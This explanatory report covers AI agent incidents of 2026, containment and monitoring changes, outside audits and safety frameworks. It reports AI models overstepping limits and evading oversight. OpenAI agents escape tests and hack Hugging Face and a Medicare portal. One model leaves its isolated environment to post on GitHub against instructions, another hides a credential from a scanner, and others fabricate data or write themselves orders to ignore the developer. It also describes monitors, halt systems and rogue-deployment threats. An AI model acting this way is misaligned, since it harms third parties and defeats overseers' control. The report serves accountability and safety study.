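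OpenAI disclosed the incident in stages. Its first notice (OpenAI, 2026) described the escape and the flaws but not the earlier warnings. A week later, OpenAI added that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI staff revealed the May activity at Black Hat, a security conference. OpenAI disclosed the June alert in its technical report of 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that the report also disclosed access to the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company.

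OpenAI then began rewriting its response plan. The new version will list behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and specify who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

### A pause that worked, and its limits

OpenAI had recently handled a milder case better. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored use of the model. When told to post some results only to Slack, the model instead followed a benchmark's public instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other researchers had already seen the method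 and used it. In another task, the model disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

OpenAI's earlier tests had missed these failures because the tests suited models that stop when they meet an obstacle. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless by itself. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it.

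When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier work, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. The company judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity, including a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if it had not timed out. That rating is fair for the damage done, but a response plan should also cover what such a command could have done elsewhere.

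OpenAI published this account on 20 July, several weeks after staff had started using the model again. On the same day, OpenAI discovered its link to the Hugging Face intrusion. It had deliberately left these safeguards off in the hacking tests. OpenAI had learned to supervise a persistent model its staff used for work, but had not applied the lesson to models it was still testing.

### Cases that came to light late

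In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Late disclosure can matter more to a government than the damage itself, because officials cannot check what an intruder took or warn anyone until they know about the breach.

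Some of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September were nearly a year old. Models had uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user, once in October 2025 and once in January. Another model looked for exposed passwords to online services and made up company earnings data when it could not get the data it needed. An unreleased model related to Astra wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 summaries containing such text.

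Other developers had similar failures. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system, because an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly. The Office of Representative Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) includes this case in an account of the political reaction.

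According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's because its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is hard to reconcile with its confidence in August.

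In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that bioweapons filters had been disabled for contractors. The failure did not involve a misbehaving model. The filters were off for eleven months, during which The Next Web counted 133 million conversations, or about 400,000 a day. Contractors are easier to trace than anonymous users, which lowers the risk, but the length of the gap is worrying. A disabled filter triggers no alerts, so it can be mistaken for a working filter that has had nothing to block. Anthropic could detect this kind of failure by regularly sending a harmless test request that the filter should block.

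| Event | When it began | When outsiders heard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July 2026 | About two months later | About 2 months |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | June 2026 | September 2026 | About 3 months |
| First upload to a public hosting service | October 2025 | September 2026 | About 11 months |
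| Missing filters at Anthropic | At least eleven months before disclosure | August 2026 | At least 11 months |

The gap was shortest in the Hugging Face case, where the victim noticed the intrusion itself. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its records helped OpenAI recognise its own agents.

### Changes to containment and monitoring

OpenAI's first repairs made it harder for one broken component to expose everything else. The company removed the package service from its research environment, isolated risky code more strongly, and added a second, independent set of network controls. Frontier training has run offline since a research model got online in September. 日本時事新聞 reports that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

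OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack the new containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists three kinds of weakness the models found: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should be separate. These are much the same failures that led to the Hugging Face incident. Finding them in a deliberate search was much better than finding them through another victim, but they showed that the stronger isolation could still be breached.

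Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. Monitoring adds roughly 20% overhead, though this varies widely between tasks. With a fixed supply of chips, a developer could do about a sixth less of the monitored work.

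This monitoring offers less protection if a model's written reasoning is misleading. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki warned that a model's reasoning does not always reflect its motives accurately, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Detectors that look at internal activity may help, and the automated investigators also check what the model does. However, outside testers found several ways around the monitoring that OpenAI had in July.

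Stopping a model used to be slow because staff had to find every place where it was running. OpenAI took until 23 July to shut down the family of research models involved in the Hugging Face incident, and on 29 July it found one more copy running. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central halt system now tracks every research job that runs a model. If the system fails, the models' output stops, so an agent could not keep working by disabling it.

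The system's 35-second limit for stopping a job starts only once the decision to intervene has been made. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, then to rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. A dangerous job could therefore run for an hour before the halt began. Automatic stops remove much of this delay for clear breaches such as reaching the internet, but people still have to judge ambiguous behaviour, as they did on 27 June.

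### Did the standards work?

Developers published most of what the public knows about these failures. OpenAI described its mistakes in detail, had the security company CrowdStrike check its findings, and let METR and Redwood Research publish a separate investigation. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was disclosing cases voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework with explicit standards for disclosure. On this reading, the standards worked like those in aviation, where investigators publish the causes of accidents so that others can avoid them.

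The comparison is fair for what happened after the Hugging Face incident, but the frameworks were also supposed to prevent such events, and they did that badly. OpenAI required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and in July it had not placed any model at that level. The requirement therefore did not cover the research model that attacked Hugging Face, even though that model was capable enough to break into another company.

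Better thresholds would have solved only part of the problem. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts believe basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents, and the evidence supports this view. OpenAI had given many separate research jobs the same credentials for the package service, and staff restarted the tests after seeing agents take control of the service. Chen blamed both inadequate controls and unexpectedly fast improvement in the models. The models did improve faster than the company expected, but a safety framework for frontier models has to allow for such surprises.

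OpenAI let the test continue after the June failure but paused work after the September one. The second response was more cautious, but OpenAI's containment had still failed twice in three months.

The number of incidents a developer reports is a poor measure of its safety. OpenAI found many of its cases by going back through millions of records with better monitors, and a company that searched less would have found fewer. To compare developers fairly, outsiders would also need to know how much of its activity each company had monitored and how far back it had looked.

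## Audits and outside reviews of models and companies

Most of what the public knows about a developer's safety comes from the developer, which has a commercial interest in appearing safe. Outside checks are useful if they give people a reason to believe the developer's claims other than trust in the developer. Whether they do depends on what the outsiders may examine, who pays them, how skilled they are and whether anyone has to act on what they find.

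### Kinds of outside check

An audit is a systematic check of claims or practices against stated criteria, by people independent of those who did the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits of frontier developers more strictly. Auditors would have deep access to non-public information, verify the company's specific safety and security claims, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. By this definition, frontier AI auditing did not exist at the end of 2025.

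People also use the word "audit" for checks that establish much less:

| Kind of check | What outsiders do | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test a model | What the model did under the test conditions | How the company uses the model, and what its other models can do |
| Review of an argument | Look for weak steps in the company's case for safety | Whether the evidence presented supports the conclusion | Whether that evidence is true and complete |
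| Audit | Compare records, interviews and tests with stated criteria | Whether the company kept its promises or met a standard | Whether the standard is strict enough |
| Certificate | Check the company's processes against a published standard | Whether the company has those processes and follows them | Whether a model is dangerous |
| Embedded evaluation | Work inside the company for a long period | How staff make safety decisions in practice | Anything the company withholds |

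A developer might claim that its filters check every conversation for help with biological weapons. An evaluator could send forbidden requests to the public product to see whether the filters block them, and a reviewer could assess whether working filters would be enough to justify the release. Neither check would have revealed that Anthropic's filters were off for contractors for eleven months.

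An auditor could have found the gap by taking a random sample of conversations from every kind of account and checking whether the filters had run. If the filters had missed 1% of all conversations, a sample of 300 would have had about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one missed conversation. But if the company had supplied a sample from only the public product, the chance would have been zero.

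Certificates are the most familiar of these checks, because business customers often ask for them. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses how a service company protects its customers' data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certificate covers how a company manages information security, and an ISO 42001 certificate covers how it manages AI. Certifiers normally issue both for three years and check the company annually.

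Good information security makes it harder to steal a model's weights, so security certificates are somewhat relevant to catastrophic risk. However, the company decides which parts of its business a certificate covers. A certificate for the service that customers use may leave out the computers on which researchers train and test new models.

### Internal audit

Large companies in other industries usually also have their own auditors. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), the governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued that AI companies should have them too. Internal auditors assess whether a company's risk management works. They are employees but report directly to the board of directors, so executives cannot easily suppress an unwelcome finding.

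Schuett expected that internal auditors could identify safety practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. The board needs its own source of information because it otherwise depends on the executives it is supposed to oversee. Schuett acknowledged that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on the people who do it.

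Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team does a narrower kind of internal review. It wrote a critique of the company's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, and Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft. The team's researchers can understand a technical argument about misalignment better than most professional auditors could. But a critique of one argument does not check whether the company runs its safeguards as described, which was the check needed when the contractors' filters were off. OpenAI's dissent reports on its safety cases have the same limit.

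### Levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, so a reader who sees only the word "audited" cannot tell how much to rely on the result. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assume that major investment begins soon.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors could detect | Rough cost | Feasible |
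|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in policies | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings, full safety documents, and interviews across the company | Careless practice, selective reporting of results, and policies that staff do not follow | $1 million or more | 2026 |
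| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, staff and decisions | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

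The main difference between the levels is how far auditors have to trust the company. At AAL-1, they take most of its statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that the company is not deceiving them. AAL-4 is for cases where that assumption would be too risky, such as checking whether the United States and China are complying with an agreement on AI safety.

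Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Three METR employees co-wrote the paper, so this judgement is not entirely independent, though AAL-1 is a modest rating.

They also want auditors to examine whole companies, because an accurate finding about one product can give a false impression of the rest. The incidents of 2026 support this, since an audit of ChatGPT could have gone well and still missed the unreleased research model that attacked Hugging Face. The contractors' filters show a related problem, in which the same model is well protected in one setting and poorly protected in another.

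An audit also goes out of date when the company changes a model, a filter or the tools a model can use. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. They also suggest that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing systems continuously.

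### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk documents between October 2025 and November 2026. In these reviews, METR mostly assesses Anthropic's arguments, although it has increasingly collected its own evidence.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR read the unredacted report and samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and interviewed key employees. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the argument seemed to depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. These are good questions, but a company that wanted to mislead METR could have answered them falsely.

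METR graded its objections by whether they threatened the conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR found no critical issue, meaning one likely to overturn the result. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might follow misaligned motives "instinctually", without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read. METR considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk was low.

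Anthropic had also asked METR to comment publicly on what Anthropic removed from the published report. Such comment is useful because readers cannot judge for themselves whether a redaction matters. METR looked at what kind of information was removed, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether the public's interest in knowing outweighed them, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of some evidence it had withheld about differences between its models.

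In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak. It worried that the model had recognised Anthropic's alignment tests, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that Anthropic did not have when it released the model.

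METR's next review, published in May, was its most critical. It concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its argument that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and poorly framed to show much, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it.

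METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. The tests are the better evidence, since a company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it. Without this later evidence, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. A developer can therefore reach a reasonable verdict with a poor argument. This matters because the next model may be more dangerous, and the same argument would still look reassuring.

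METR published two reviews of the August 2026 Risk Report. Jurkovic and colleagues covered misalignment in a fairly light review in October. Anthropic redacted nothing from it, and METR did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication.

METR had much greater access for the November review. It judged the risk from automated research low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how close the question was. Anthropic's public report put the speed-up below a factor of 2, while the private version gave a central estimate just under 2. The company considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed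 readers better than "less than two".

This is a strong argument for outside access. The public wording was defensible, but it made a borderline result sound like a clear one, and only someone who had read the private report could have pointed this out.

METR also made its own estimate for October. According to Brinsa, most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In the main analysis, Anthropic's index of general capability had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. All of these ranges include a threshold of 2, so even a well-informed outsider could not establish whether Anthropic had crossed it.

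### Four companies at once

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined a single threat at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Between 16 February and 16 March, each company let METR test its most capable internal models, read their unedited reasoning and see non-public information about how staff used and monitored the models.

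METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to shut it down, but METR expected this to become much easier for them within months. Two months after publication, OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests and attacked Hugging Face. The attack fell short of a full rogue deployment, but it bore out METR's concern about what agents could do inside a company before anyone noticed.

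The four companies could not block the report, but METR needed their approval to publish any non-public information about them. They could redact this information or have METR make it anonymous. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small edits in response to their comments.

Each company could also leave the project at any point before approving this information, without METR telling anyone. This makes the report less informative about the industry, because readers would not know if a fifth company had joined, done badly and left. METR acknowledges that it designed the project this way partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. It also avoided inviting comparisons between them and left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor especially relevant. Each decision may have been sensible, but together they meant that companies risked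 little by taking part.

METR has also tested developers' safeguards by trying to break them. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A three-week test at Anthropic, published in March 2026, had a similar result.

### Government testing before release

Governments test some models before public release, mainly through the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues report that these tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Some government testers have also had deeper access than most private evaluators, including to models' reasoning and to internal documents.

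The British institute's work on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra suggests its testers are capable. Governments can also use secret intelligence about weapons and hostile states, and they don't depend on AI companies for income.

Brundage and colleagues argue against leaving audits mainly to governments. Public agencies struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and they may adapt too slowly to new kinds of model. Putting one institution in charge of both regulation and auditing would also concentrate a great deal of power. Brundage and colleagues prefer the arrangement used in finance, where private firms carry out audits and public authorities set the rules and punish negligence. This division of labour is reasonable, but it does not yet exist for AI. Government tests focus on models, so they usually show little about whether a company follows its own safety procedures.

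### How much outsiders can see

Outside reviewers need access to find problems the company has missed or played down. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer, according to Brundage and colleagues. Even evaluators with special access often have little time. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 for its assessment. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text.

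Embedded evaluators could see much more than a reviewer who reads only the finished report, which gives the reasons the company chose to write down. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them as people who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They can follow a model through training, watch decisions as staff make them and talk to anyone involved. This could help them find out what happens when a written policy is inconvenient, which is the hardest part of an audit.

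Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions about safety without an Anthropic veto. That is a clear improvement on the terms of METR's misalignment review, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely.

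An outside reviewer's right to publish its conclusions is less valuable if the company can remove the evidence for them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its overall conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list in general terms the important evidence it could not discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. According to Brinsa, METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

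Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up their own research. This is a serious reason, because faster progress elsewhere is one of the dangers the assessment was about. But it applies to almost any good evidence about how AI speeds up research, so the public will see the least evidence about the threshold that is hardest to judge. A year after the 2025 pilot, in which Anthropic redacted little, METR saw far more but could show readers only a small part of what had persuaded it.

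Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that published evidence is more important than an auditor's verdict. She gives three reasons. Competing companies mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could help set standards if they had the facts. Readers can tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one only if they can examine its work. The last reason is the most important for audits, because a public that can't examine an auditor's work has to trust the auditor instead of the developer.

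Giving auditors deep access also creates a security risk, since anyone who wants a developer's secrets could attack its auditor instead. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a large amount of METR's credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

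METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality to limit the damage from a leak. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Brundage and colleagues suggest further protections, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors. These measures also let the company watch its auditors, but it should not be able to see which tests they plan to run.

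### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic says independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its agreement with the consulting firm Accenture is hard to reconcile with this. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation work.

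Anthropic says that funding from a shared industry fund or a government would be better, but that neither exists yet. Paying an evaluator directly may be better than having none, but financial auditing shows why it is risky. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after their auditors failed to stop major frauds, as a warning about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Accenture has many other clients, but its evaluators could still face pressure to protect a valuable partnership.

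Anthropic did not pay METR for the Mythos 5.1 assessment, and in August 2026 METR announced that it had received funding commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. However, METR uses access and computing credit from the companies it evaluates, both for evaluations and for its general research. A company could make METR's work much harder by withdrawing them.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the independence standards for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job.

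METR wrote that the February report failed to support its conclusion, which an evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have done. But METR has also admitted that its need for good relations with companies affected what it included in the four-company report. Its ties are a good reason to have several evaluators that don't share friends, offices and assumptions, though they don't make its findings worthless. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and, in October, was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

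The company under review usually chooses its reviewer, which lets it avoid a strict one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Anthropic took a smaller step in version 3.2 of its policy, which lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report. This power is useful even if the trust rarely uses it, because Anthropic's executives cannot assume that a weak report will escape scrutiny. But it does little for the public if the trust always leaves the decision about outside review to the executives, as it did in August.

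Outside reviews are becoming more frequent, but they often arrive late:

| Anthropic's document | METR's review | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | Published together |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, version of 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 days |
| Risk Report, February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | At least 69 days |
| Risk Report, 14 August 2026, on misalignment | 20 October 2026 | 67 days |
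| Risk Report, 14 August 2026, on automated research | 5 November 2026 | 83 days |

METR's verdict on automated research appeared almost four months after 15 July, the date it concerned. Risk Reports are three to six months apart, so a review can appear when the next report is nearly due. METR's list also contains no review of Anthropic's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Reviewing those sections would require different expertise.

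### Whether outsiders know enough

Even an honest auditor with full access needs a reliable way to measure risk, and METR could not always find one. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did so well that the tasks could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on background trends and information from Anthropic.

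*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and the independence of evaluators. Cotra goes further and thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" for loss of control. Accountants can check a company's books against established rules, but there is no agreed method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about this are often too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra would prefer outsiders to spend more time investigating open questions, as scientists do, and less time checking a company's existing claims.

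This objection is convincing for the largest questions about misalignment, but auditors can still check many other things, such as whether a filter was running, whether monitors covered a training run, or whether staff followed the rules for pausing a test. OpenAI and Anthropic both failed at such basic matters in 2026, and finding those failures did not require a theory of how AI might escape control.

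Other developers are among the few organisations with the technical skill to evaluate a frontier model, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems in 2025. But they are direct competitors, so each has a reason to find faults in the other's model and to avoid setting a standard it could not meet itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest instead that a lead auditor hire specialists in fields such as biology and computer security, and that an accreditation body check the auditors' qualifications.

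### Whether a review can change a decision

METR's reviews have changed what Anthropic writes. Anthropic answered many of METR's objections to the pilot report before publishing it, and METR expected corrections to the February Risk Report too. OpenAI also responded to METR's recommendations on the safety experiments for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download.

There is less evidence that these reviews have changed what Anthropic does with its models. Most appeared after release, when the company had already made its decision. METR cannot delay a launch or a training run, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The evaluators have similar access but less power, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

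Supporters of outside review can reply that publicity puts pressure on companies, because a company that ignores a critical report risks losing customers, employees and the goodwill of governments. This pressure works best when the finding is clear and the auditor can publish the evidence. A company can much more easily dismiss a heavily redacted judgement that a model plausibly crossed a threshold.

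To give auditors more leverage, Brundage and colleagues propose that they draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. METR already reports whether redactions affected its findings, but it does not treat missing evidence as a sign of danger. Anthropic could turn down individual requests during the acceleration assessment, and under this rule each unjustified refusal would have counted against the company.

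## How firm the written commitments are

An auditor checks a developer against stated criteria, and for most safety matters those criteria come from the developer's own framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily. The exact wording also matters legally, because California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

### Four grades of commitment

A commitment is a statement about a developer's future conduct definite enough for others to tell whether the developer has kept it. Safety frameworks mix commitments with similar-sounding statements that bind the developer to much less. In a promise to act, the developer names a step it will take or avoid. A promise to assess covers only testing, reviewing or reporting, and leaves the developer free to decide what to do about the result. A stated aim is something the developer hopes or expects to achieve, and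 a recommendation to others is about what companies in general should do.

The table grades clauses from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and *Frontier Governance Framework* and from version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Grade | Clause | Framework | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to act | If a model reaches the Critical level, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Preparedness Framework | Developing the model further without specifying them |
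| Promise to act | "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | Responsible Scaling Policy | Weakening the current filters, access controls or security |
| Promise to act | "we will update this FGF as our processes and regulatory requirements change" | Frontier Governance Framework | Never updating the text, though the clause sets no date |
| Promise to assess | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Responsible Scaling Policy | Letting more than six months pass |
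| Promise to assess | If OpenAI thinks a model needs deeper testing, outsiders will evaluate it "when available and feasible" | Preparedness Framework | Hard to establish, because OpenAI decides what is feasible |
| Stated aim | "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model reaches Critical | Preparedness Framework | Nothing, since an expectation can simply prove wrong |
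| Recommendation | "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely | Responsible Scaling Policy | Nothing, since Anthropic does not commit to following it alone |

A promise to act can be less firm in practice than a promise to assess. OpenAI lists the halt under "safeguard guidelines", and it decides both when a model is Critical and when it has specified enough safeguards. Anthropic's promise to publish Risk Reports is much less demanding, but anyone can check whether the reports appear on time.

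Even a clear promise can be hard to apply. Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections was in force for months while its bioweapons filters were off for contractors. Anthropic could argue that the policy allows exemptions for trusted users, but it would take a generous reading of that exception to cover eleven months without filters.

### How outsiders score the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

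Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could improve a great deal by copying one another. The gap between the median and the best existing practice was widest in governance (20% against 75%), perhaps because companies can borrow governance methods from older industries. It was narrowest in risk analysis (17% against 39%), where even the leading developers are still working out what to do.

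Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks nobody has yet identified. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do, rather than safeguards. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in a young field, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that the study measures whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company with careful staff and a thin document would score badly. The 54% figure shows that each practice is possible for some company, but not that one company could manage all of them at once.

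The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, with an A worth 4.0 points. They used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
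| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. Two of the indicators also favour companies that cooperate with the institute or share its views, since they measure whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

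Both assessments put Anthropic first, but they are not fully independent. The institute grades frameworks on the same four components as the SaferAI study.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approached dangerous levels. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed weaker commitments in some revised frameworks. They warned that outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company lists and explains its changes.

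### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

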